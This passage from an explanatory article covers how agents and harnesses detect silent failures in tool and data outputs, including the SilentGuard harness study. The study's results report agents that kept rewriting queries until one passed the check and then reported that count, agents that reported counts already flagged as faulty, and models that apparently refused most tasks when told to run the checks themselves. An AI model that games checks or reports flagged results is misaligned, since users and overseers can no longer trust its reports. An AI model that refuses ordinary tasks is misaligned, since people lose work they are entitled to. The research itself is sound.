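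| The model itself declined | Only from the wording of the reply |
| The model returned nothing | `stop_reason` is `end_turn`, as for a normal reply, but there is no content |
| The input failed validation | The request fails with error status 400 |

All of these except the failed validation arrive as successful responses, so a program that checks only for status 200 will treat a blocked reply as a normal one.

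According to Anthropic, empty replies occur mostly after tool results, often because a developer has added text straight after the result. Anthropic's sample code for handling stop reasons returns empty text when the reply contains no text, so anyone who copies it will pass that placeholder downstream. Another sample adds "[Response truncated due to max_tokens limit]" to the end of an incomplete reply. The notice works well for a human reader, but a program would store it as part of the answer.

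The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to tools, separates two kinds of error:

- **Protocol errors** mean that something was wrong with the request itself, for example because the tool does not exist. The harness may show them to the model but doesn't have to. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the guide to one of the standard's software kits, describes them as errors the model never sees.
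- **Tool execution errors** mean that the tool could not do what the model asked. They arrive as ordinary results with a field named `isError` set to true, and the harness should show them to the model.

*Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted change to the Model Context Protocol standard, classifies a date in the wrong format as a tool execution error, because a model can correct the mistake only if it receives the error message.

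A tool can also publish a schema for its results. The tool must then follow the schema, and the harness should check that it does. In the standard's weather example, the schema requires a temperature, a description and a humidity. If the humidity sensor fails, the tool can either report an error, which withholds a good temperature reading, or make up a humidity. Allowing null for the humidity would avoid both problems.

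All these fields depend on the upstream component detecting its own failure, which the job-search service did not do when it received "internship".

### Schema, range and rate-of-change checks

The simplest checks test only a value's form. A schema check rejects "N/A" in a humidity field that accepts only numbers, but it accepts -999.

A harness can also check requests before sending them. If a service publishes a list of its parameters, the harness can reject a request with a misnamed filter. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports that ChEMBL, a chemistry database, ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Checking parameter names does not catch a bad value under a valid name. For example, the wildlife database iNaturalist accepts a date written as DD/MM/YYYY, ignores it and returns the unfiltered count.

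Setting range limits requires some knowledge of which values are plausible. OpenAI's limits of -130 and 130 would exclude a reading of -999, but not a 0 from a dead sensor or 70 °F recorded as 70 °C.

A rule for detecting missing values may suit one column but not another. *detect_missing*, a function for the statistics language R, marks negative values as missing by default and has a setting for codes such as 99. In a column of bank balances, marking negative values as missing could erase every overdraft, so by default the function skips any value that has no label in the dataset.

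Rate-of-change limits also need the previous value. If an office never cools by more than 2 °C in five minutes, a drop from 21 °C to 0 °C in that time exposes the dead sensor that the range limits missed. A sensor stuck at 21 °C would pass because its readings never change. The time of the last update can reveal a stuck value, as it could have for LUNA's price, if the upstream component records when it made the measurement and not just when it sent the message.

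A program can learn such limits from past data, but it may learn them from too few examples. SilentGuard, the system in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned rule as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of good results on which the rule has held. The estimate is 10% after 8 such results and 1% after 98.

### Statistical detection of disguised missing values

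A program that has a whole column of data can look for values that seem to be codes for missing data, even if nobody has listed them. For *FAHES* (2018), Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues checked 100 tables by hand, mostly from public collections, and found disguised missing values in more than half. Their system has separate detectors for values with an unusual form, numbers far from the rest, and codes that look like ordinary data.

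To check the form, the system turns each value into a pattern. "Male" becomes one capital letter followed by three small ones. A pattern is suspicious if it covers less than 1% of the different values in the column. The system also scores repetition, because people often hold down one key to get past a compulsory field:

score = (length of repeated part ÷ length of value) × (length of repeated part ÷ length of longest value in the column)

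In a column of ten-digit phone numbers, 5555555555 scores 1 × 1 = 1. The entry 55 scores 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 because short repetitions often occur in real data.

Many programs look for outliers only where values are sparse, so they can miss a placeholder that appears many times. The 35 zeros among the Pima women's blood pressures, for example, are far from the other readings but form a cluster of their own. The system therefore leaves out all copies of the value it is testing and measures how close the remaining values are to it. When it tests 0, almost no remaining readings are nearby.

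To detect codes that look like ordinary values, Qahtan and colleagues build on a method by Hua and Pei. Suppose an airline's sign-up form has "male" preselected, and 2,000 of 10,000 customers skip the question. If they skip it at random, they have about the same mix of ages, towns and travel habits as all 10,000, and about the same proportion of women. The rows marked "male" therefore contain a large group that resembles the whole table, which they would not if they included only men.

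The program looks for the value whose rows contain the largest and closest such group. It measures resemblance by how often pairs of values occur together, compared with chance:

correlation of a and b = P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))

If business travel and a home in London occur together in the whole table twice as often as they would by chance, they should do so in the hidden group too.

The method can raise false alarms. Hua and Pei point out that many people file their tax returns on the last day. Those people may well resemble taxpayers in general, so the program could mistake that real date for a default. It can also miss a code if the people with missing answers differ from everyone else, for example if only very ill patients skip a height measurement.

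On 32 tables, Qahtan and colleagues' system found 73–98% of the placeholder codes, depending on where the tables came from. Only 37–52% of the values it reported were codes, but it is still useful for screening because a person has only a few values per column to check. With a general outlier detector, under 4% of the reported values were correct. The system processed the Pima data in 0.04 seconds and a table of 140,056 road accidents in about seven minutes.

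The system deliberately ignores rare codes, which have little effect on averages. It could not have stopped Citigroup's order, because a single -1 in a live price field forms no pattern.

### Why the response alone is not enough

Suppose an agent asks a catalogue of tissue samples how many tumour samples passed a quality test, and the catalogue replies 240. That reply could come from either of these situations:

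| | The service works | The service ignores the quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour samples that passed | 240 | 150 |
| Reply | 240 | 240 |

A check that examines only the reply receives the same input in both situations, so it must either accept 240 both times and let the wrong answer through, or reject it both times and discard the right one. A more capable AI judge has the same limit. In SilentGuard's tests, a judge that saw no further evidence barely reduced the number of wrong answers.

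Background knowledge can change how likely an error seems. If only about 60% of samples usually pass and the catalogue has 240 tumour samples, a count of 240 is suspicious. But the count would also be 240 if every sample in the batch had passed. To distinguish the two cases, the harness must make at least one more query to get evidence that differs between them.

### Second sources and reading back

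Repeating a request rarely helps, because a service that fails to apply a filter will normally fail every time. A second source is more useful if it gets the value in a different way. The price on any large exchange would have shown that Moonwell's price of $1.12 for cbETH was wrong. The comparison needs some tolerance, since two accurate sources seldom agree exactly, and a mismatch doesn't show which source is wrong.

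It also can't catch an error that both sources share, as Ariane 5's two guidance units did.

Reading a record back after writing to it catches changes that never took effect. Suppose an agent cancels a hotel booking and the service returns "success". The harness then looks up the booking, finds it still active and reports a failure. The check takes one extra query per change. But it can't show whether the change was sensible. After a Citigroup employee credited $81 trillion to a customer, a check would have found $81 trillion in the account, matching the entry. Another program may also change the record just after the check.

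### The count identity

An invariant can expose a wrong answer without a second source. Let N(X) be the number of records that meet condition X. Every record that meets A either meets B or does not, and no record does both. Counting the two groups separately must therefore give the same total as counting them together:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the catalogue has 400 samples, of which 240 come from tumours, and 150 of those 240 passed the quality test. The agent asks for tumour samples that passed. The harness sends two more queries and compares the counts:

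| Query | Correct service | Service that ignores the quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour and passed | 150 | 240 |
| Tumour and not passed | 90 | 240 |
| Sum of these two counts | 240 | 480 |
| Tumour | 240 | 240 |

With the faulty service, the sum is 240 + 240 = 480 instead of 240, so the harness detects an error without needing the right answer. In general, a service that ignores B gives a sum of 2 × N(A), which equals N(A) only if N(A) is 0. In that case no record meets A, and the reply of 0 is correct anyway.

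The identity also detects a service that treats "and" as "or". Every tumour sample then appears in both of the first two counts, and every other sample appears in one of them. The sum is 400 + 240 = 640, which is too large by the size of the catalogue. For a request with several conditions, the harness repeats the test for each one, which takes two extra queries per condition.

#### What the identity misses

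If a faulty service gives the same reply c to every query, the identity requires c + c = c, which is true only for 0. Checking the identity therefore detects a constant -1 or 240 but not a constant 0.

An unrecognised search term is a more common problem. When the directory of people and jobs received "vice_president" instead of `vp`, it found no matches. If the directory also counts everyone as "not vice_president", the harness gets 0 + N(A) = N(A), so the identity holds despite the wrong term. Checking search terms against a list of permitted terms would catch the mistake.

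The identity also holds if the service consistently applies the wrong condition. Suppose a search for "batch_1" also matches "batch_10" and "batch_11". Those extra samples move from the "not batch_1" count to the "batch_1" count, and the total stays the same. The identity cannot show whether the agent asked the right question, either. In SilentGuard's replay of 60 wrong answers from real services, it held for 38 because the agent had not written the query the task needed.

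The check can also raise false alarms. If 10 tumour samples have no test result, a database that follows SQL's rules for null will leave them out of both "passed" and "not passed". The harness then gets 150 + 80 = 230 instead of 240. A third query for samples with no result would find the missing 10, but SilentGuard does not send one. The check will also fail if the service cannot process "not", or if someone adds a record between queries.

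Many services don't support the necessary queries. Of 84 operations the researchers found in the documentation of 13 public services, 25 allowed the count identity. A simpler test, which 56 allowed, changes the value of a filter and checks whether the count changes. If searches for human genes and mouse genes both return 37,885, the service is probably ignoring the species. This test caught 26 of 28 ignored filters in real services, but it can raise a false alarm if two real counts are equal.

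### Which methods catch which outputs

Plausible inventions are the hardest to catch. Of these methods, only a second source and the count identity offer much protection against an invented figure, and both need extra queries:

| Method | Sentinel value | Default value | Empty result from an unrecognised term | Plausible invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option type or error field | Makes it unnecessary | Yes, if the upstream component marks it | Only if the service detects the problem | No |
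| Schema check | Only if it has the wrong type | No | Yes, if the schema lists the permitted terms | No |
| Range and rate-of-change limits | Usually | If it is out of range or causes a jump | If zero is implausible | Rarely |
| Statistical detection | If it is frequent | If it is frequent | No | No |
| Second source | Yes | Yes, unless it is close to the real value | Yes, if the source recognises the term | Yes, if the source is independent |
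| Reading back after a write | Only if it replaced the value sent | Only if it replaced the value sent | No | Only an invented confirmation |
| Count identity (counts only) | Yes | Yes, unless every count is 0 | No | Usually |

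## Whether to warn, block, substitute or continue

Once a check flags a value, a system can pass it on with a warning, block it, substitute another value or continue as normal. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, published in November 2026, presents SilentGuard, a system that blocks flagged values, and tests most of these options on the same agents and faults.

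### Silent failures in research databases

The researchers first sent flawed requests to 15 public research APIs. Eleven of them returned a wrong or incomplete result at least once, with a success status and no warning:

| Flaw in the request | Services that failed silently |
|---|---|
| A misnamed filter | 10 of 15 |
| More records per page than the service allows | 6 of 14 |
| A typing error in a filter's value | 3 of 14 |

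Some services returned counts up to 691 times too large when a filter was misnamed. Smaller errors may be more dangerous because they are harder to notice. iNaturalist returned 18,185 records instead of 11,212, and few people would question that number. The other five services rejected the misnamed filter with an error, so a service doesn't have to fail silently.

### What agents did with a warning

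The main experiment used a catalogue of 400 invented records. In each of 36 tasks, agents had to find how many records met two or three conditions. The researchers gave the server a fault that repeated on every call, such as ignoring the last condition. The server returned only a count, so agents could not find the error by reading the records. The harness tested each count by running extra queries and applying the count identity.

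The table shows averages for seven open models. The last column comes from runs without a fault.

| Safeguard | Wrong | Correct | No number given | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Prompt that urges caution and allows "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Warning that the count failed the check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
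| Warning, plus the same prompt | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

Giving a model permission to abstain had no effect on its own, and giving it evidence of a fault had little. Together they worked well on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. With SilentGuard, that share was below 4% for every model.

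The researchers also had a language model judge each count. When the judge had only the request and the reply, about 71% of answers were wrong, whether its verdict was used to advise the agent or to block the count. When it also had the extra queries, it flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault. Blocking the flagged counts cut wrong answers to 6.1%. Passing the verdict to the agent as advice left 71.2% wrong, because agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs.

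The agents had noticed the warnings. In tests with an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings, by contrast, had not scrolled through them.

Hiding the failed count also helped. In one variant, where the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed count visible, wrong answers rose to 8.8% on average and 24.8% for one model. About half of them came from agents that kept changing the query until a different one passed, then reported that query's count.

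Three commercial models from OpenAI did no better without a safeguard:

| Model | No safeguard | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrong | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, wrong | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, wrong | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |
| All three, correct without a fault | 92.1% | 71.8% | 78.7% | 98.1% |

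A warning was enough for Sol, but it made all three models less accurate when there was no fault. When the researchers told these models to run the check themselves, only 4.5% of answers were wrong, but accuracy on tasks with no fault fell to 20.4%, probably because the models refused most tasks.

### The cost in unanswered questions

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. With a fault present, it also reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of those answers were right by luck, and others were right because the fault affected only the check's own queries.

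The loss looks smaller when only some calls are faulty. If a quarter of calls are faulty, unguarded agents answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers are wrong. With SilentGuard, they answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. Per 100 tasks, agents with SilentGuard give about 20 fewer wrong answers and three fewer correct ones.

The main experiment used only faults that the check could detect. The researchers later wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that leave the count identity intact. In a separate test, agents had to list the matching records. On new faults, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists also fell, from 56.7% to 7.1%.

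Agents using nine real services received documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Just checking the filter's name against the service's published list worked equally well, with 21.0% wrong answers. After a rejection, the agent can rewrite the request, often with the right name from the list.

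When the documentation instead gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, the name check didn't help. SilentGuard's other checks cut wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct. Blocking seems to lead to correct answers only if the agent learns how to correct its request.

Blocking is also a poor response to faults that clear by themselves. On another benchmark, where a fault affected only the first call, sending every call twice succeeded in 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. However, the duplicate calls also repeated bookings, payments and messages, averaging 2.36 repeated actions per run.

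SilentGuard needs no extra model calls, but it doubled the time per faulty run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, and nearly tripled the amount of text the model processed.

### When blocking pays

Suppose a check flags a value that has a probability q of being bad. Using a bad value costs B, and withholding a good one costs G. The expected cost is q × B if the system uses the value and (1 - q) × G if it withholds it. Blocking is therefore cheaper if

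q > G/(B + G)

If using a bad value costs nine times as much as withholding a good one, blocking pays when q is above 10%.

The probability q depends on how common bad values are, as well as on the check. If a share r of all values is bad, and the check flags a share d of the bad values and a share f of the good ones, then

q = r × d/(r × d + (1 - r) × f)

The study's judge flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones. The table applies these rates, treating every faulty run as a bad value, although some still gave the right count:

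| Share of values that are bad | Share of flags that are right | Blocking pays if B is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66% | 0.5 × G |
| 10% | 40% | 1.5 × G |
| 1% | 6% | 17 × G |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 169 × G |

The same judge's flags can therefore be worth acting on when a service is unreliable but mostly false alarms when it is reliable. At a fault rate of 1%, the judge would flag about 1,460 of every 10,000 values, and only 82 of those flags would be correct.

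A system can also ask a person. Suppose using a bad value costs $1,000, withholding a good one costs $100 and a review costs $50. The expected costs per flagged value are:

| Fault rate | Use the value | Withhold it | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $664 | $34 | $50 |
| 1% | $56 | $94 | $50 |

At the lower rate, review is cheapest only if the reviewer is always right. A reviewer who sees 17 false alarms for every real one may soon start clicking "OK" without looking.

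Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching more errors. At a fault rate of 1%, catching every bad value would raise the share of a judge's flags that are correct only from 6% to 7%, while cutting its false alarm rate from 13.9% to 1% would raise that share to 45%. An exact check such as the count identity should have almost no false alarms, so blocking on it is sensible even when faults are rare.

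SilentGuard withholds a value when an exact check fails. When a learned rule fails, it only warns, unless the rule's estimated false-alarm rate is 1% or less, in which case it withholds the value. That exception looks too generous for reliable services, because at a fault rate of 1%, more than half of the flags could still be wrong. The exception made no difference in the study because no learned rule had enough examples to qualify.

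The researchers calculated a similar threshold from their results on faulty runs. Withholding was better than having no safeguard if a wrong answer did more than 0.2 times as much harm as a correct one did good. For lists with new kinds of fault, the threshold was 1.9, because withholding lost so many correct lists.

### The case for carrying on

Stopping a system can do more damage than letting it continue with a wrong value. CrowdStrike's software crashed millions of computers in 2024 because one value was missing. If the software had received an invented value instead, one detection rule might have misfired, but the computers would probably have kept running. The Ariane 5 inquiry similarly recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates.

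Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, tested this idea on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for its data. Such an error can crash an ordinary C program or let an attacker take control of it. Some compilers add checks that stop the program at the first such error. Rinard and colleagues built a compiler that keeps the program running by discarding invalid writes and making up a value for each invalid read.

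The made-up values run through the small whole numbers, with 0 and 1 appearing most often. A constant would be riskier, because a program that keeps reading until it finds a particular character might never stop.

The researchers tried both kinds of compiler on five widely used programs with known errors:

| Program | Version that stops at an error | Version that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pine (email) | One bad message prevents the user from reading any mail | Cuts short the sender's name in the message list |
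| Mutt (email) | Exits before the user can do anything | Treats the badly named folder as missing |
| Sendmail (mail delivery) | Exits during start-up | Rejects the attacker's address and delivers other mail |
| Midnight Commander (files) | Exits on opening a bad archive | Shows a link in the archive as broken |
| Apache (websites) | Replaces the process that failed | Answers the request correctly |

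Restarting Pine would not have helped with the bad email, because the program would have read the same message and stopped again. Google's Service Control had the same problem in 2025. Apache can replace a failed process, but during an attack the version that continued after errors handled 5.7 times as many requests as the version that stopped. The extra checks made some operations up to eight times slower, although users of the interactive programs would not have noticed the delays.

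Sendmail used the sentinel value -1 to mean that there was no next character. An attacker could put characters that the program read as -1 into an email address, which made Sendmail skip a check on the remaining space.

### When an invented value is safe

These programs could tolerate invented values because their effects didn't spread far. An error in one request had little or no effect on the next, and the program either ignored the damaged result or soon rejected it. In Mutt, for example, the error cut a folder's name short. The mail server replied that no such folder existed, and Mutt's existing error-handling code dealt with that reply.

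Rinard and colleagues expected their method to suit numerical programs less well, because one error can affect much of the result. Trading systems are an obvious example. An invented price can become an order within seconds, and no later step may reject it. Carrying on with an invented value is therefore reasonable under these conditions:

- The value affects only the current request.
- Later steps ignore the value or check it before acting.
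- Any action based on it is harmless or easy to undo.
- The program records the error so that someone can fix it.

An agent that makes up an account balance usually fails the second condition, because the user has no way to check the figure.

A later system, RCV, enforces part of the first condition when a program divides by zero or tries to follow a null pointer (Long, Sidiroglou-Douskos and Rinard, 2014, *Automatic runtime error repair and containment via recovery shepherding*). RCV repairs the error, tracks everything the repair affects and keeps those effects inside the program until they have disappeared. For 11 of 18 errors, the repaired program gave results identical or equivalent to those of the developers' later corrected version on all inputs. Containment matters because the repairs for the other seven errors did not meet that standard.

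### Using the last good value

A common compromise is to reuse the last value that passed the checks. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends this for configuration data. If new data looks implausible, for example because it is empty or much smaller than the previous version, the program should keep its previous settings, raise an alert and wait for a person to approve the change. A rule like this could have kept the old addresses in AWS's database record in 2025.

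A substituted old value must still be close enough to the truth. If the true value can move by a margin m before using the old one causes harm, and it changes by at most c per hour, the old value is safe to use for m/c hours. Suppose a freezer was at -20 °C when its sensor failed, its contents spoil above -15 °C, and it warms by at most 0.5 °C an hour. The last reading is good enough for 5/0.5 = 10 hours. If someone leaves the door open, the assumed limit of 0.5 °C an hour no longer holds.

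Reusing the last known value works well for settings that rarely change but badly for prices in a crisis, as Venus and Blizz found when they relied on LUNA's last posted price. The reused value needs to keep its original timestamp so that later components can check its age. A cautious substitute can itself cause harm, as Aave's price cap did when it fell below the real rate.

Recalculating the value is another way to replace it. SilentGuard tested a version that recounted the records by a different route. On the faults it was built for, it gave the correct count in 57.3% of runs and a wrong one in 3.0%. On the six new kinds of fault, 47.2% of its answers were wrong, and it marked 49 incorrect repairs as verified. A user could not have distinguished those from the correct ones, so a substitute should be labeled as one.

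### The dispute over tolerant protocols

Internet engineers have argued about a similar choice for decades. A famous principle for writing programs that exchange messages is to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". An early version appeared in the Internet Protocol specification of 1980, edited by Jon Postel. A later version adds that a program should normally discard faulty input without returning an error, much as the research databases did when they ignored misnamed filters.

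In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that this tolerance causes trouble over time. They accept that software must survive defects and attacks, but they object to guessing what an unexpected message means or quietly ignoring it. If existing programs accept a mistake, new programs can make the same mistake and still work. Eventually every program has to accept the mistake, and it becomes part of the protocol in practice.

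In one example, some web servers closed the connection if the opening message of an encrypted session ended with an empty extension, which the protocol allowed. So many websites used these servers that the makers of browsers and similar programs had to ensure that the last extension was never empty.

Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", in which programs reject faulty messages with a clear error so that someone fixes the cause. Rinard and colleagues had raised a related concern that their own method, by letting programs survive errors, gives programmers less reason to remove them. They suggested not using the method during development, and their compiler can log the errors.

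Strict error handling can also cause harm. BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes, originally required a network to reset the connection after receiving an invalid update. A reset disrupts every route on that connection, even though the sender might only have copied the mistake from another network. Many operators instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and a 2015 standard set precise rules for this practice. Withholding one failed count and letting the agent continue similarly limits the damage without accepting the bad data.

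The argument for strictness also depends on someone being able to update the faulty program. Thomson and Schinazi say their advice may not apply to devices that rarely or never receive updates. Their document received "broad but not unanimous" approval from the Internet Architecture Board, partly because engineers disagreed about how widely it applied. The case for strictness seems stronger for agents' tools, because a harness or an agent can often correct a rejected request within seconds, as the tests with misnamed filters showed.

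### The ozone readings of 1983

Checks can also reject true readings. The best-known example involves the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in May 1985. NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978. In the popular version of the story, NASA's computer discarded the low readings as errors, and its scientists found the hole only when they went back to the data after the British paper. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a page of teaching material, still says the scientists told the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

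The scientists who processed the data give a different account. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace the story and printed a reply from Richard McPeters of NASA. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as possible errors but never deleted them. (A Dobson unit measures the total ozone overhead, and 300 was a normal value at the South Pole.) When the team processed the October 1983 readings, it noticed a sudden rise in flagged values.

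*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that the limit existed because the program couldn't reliably process ozone totals far outside the range of 200 to 650 units. The program calculated ozone by comparing measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered that range.

By their account, the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. It then compared the satellite readings, which were below 180 units, with those of a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300. The station's readings were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and the conflict with the correct satellite readings delayed the discovery.

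The main events were:

- **October 1983:** a British scientist wrote to NASA about low readings and asked if satellite data could confirm them. The letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite's ozone data.
- **Mid-1984:** NASA processed the October data, after a backlog of about nine months, and noticed the flags. The accounts differ on the exact month.
- **October 1984:** new readings from the South Pole agreed with the satellite.
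- **December 1984:** the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference.
- **May 1985:** the British paper appeared.
- **August 1985:** NASA scientists showed their map of the hole at the conference.

The December summary is the best evidence against the popular story, because it predates the British paper by five months. Gavin Schmidt had often told that story himself. After looking into it, he attributed most of the delay to poor communication between research groups (*What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, 2017).

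However, NASA's handling of the flags had faults. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls plotting failed readings from an earlier satellite in 1978. Most of the failures were over Antarctica, and one possible cause was ozone below a limit of about 200 units. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving the question. Kleespies was recalling events from 37 years earlier, but Bhartia and McPeters also write that the earlier satellite had occasionally recorded very low values over Antarctica.

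Joseph Farman, who led the British team, said in an interview quoted by a reader below Schmidt's article that NASA had flagged about 70% of its October data and that nobody had been told. NASA accounts contradict the claim that nobody had been told, and Farman did not work there. But he was right that a program should report how much data it has set aside. The satellite took about 50 million measurements a year, so a few scattered low readings would probably have been errors. Thousands of low readings from one region in one month point to a common cause, which could be a broken instrument or a real change in the atmosphere.

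A range check based on past data can't distinguish these two causes, so failing one is a poor reason to delete a reading. NASA could correct its results because it had kept the flagged measurements. The team extrapolated its standard profiles to lower ozone levels and used these estimates to produce the 1985 maps. Later maps based on better profiles showed that the errors had been small.
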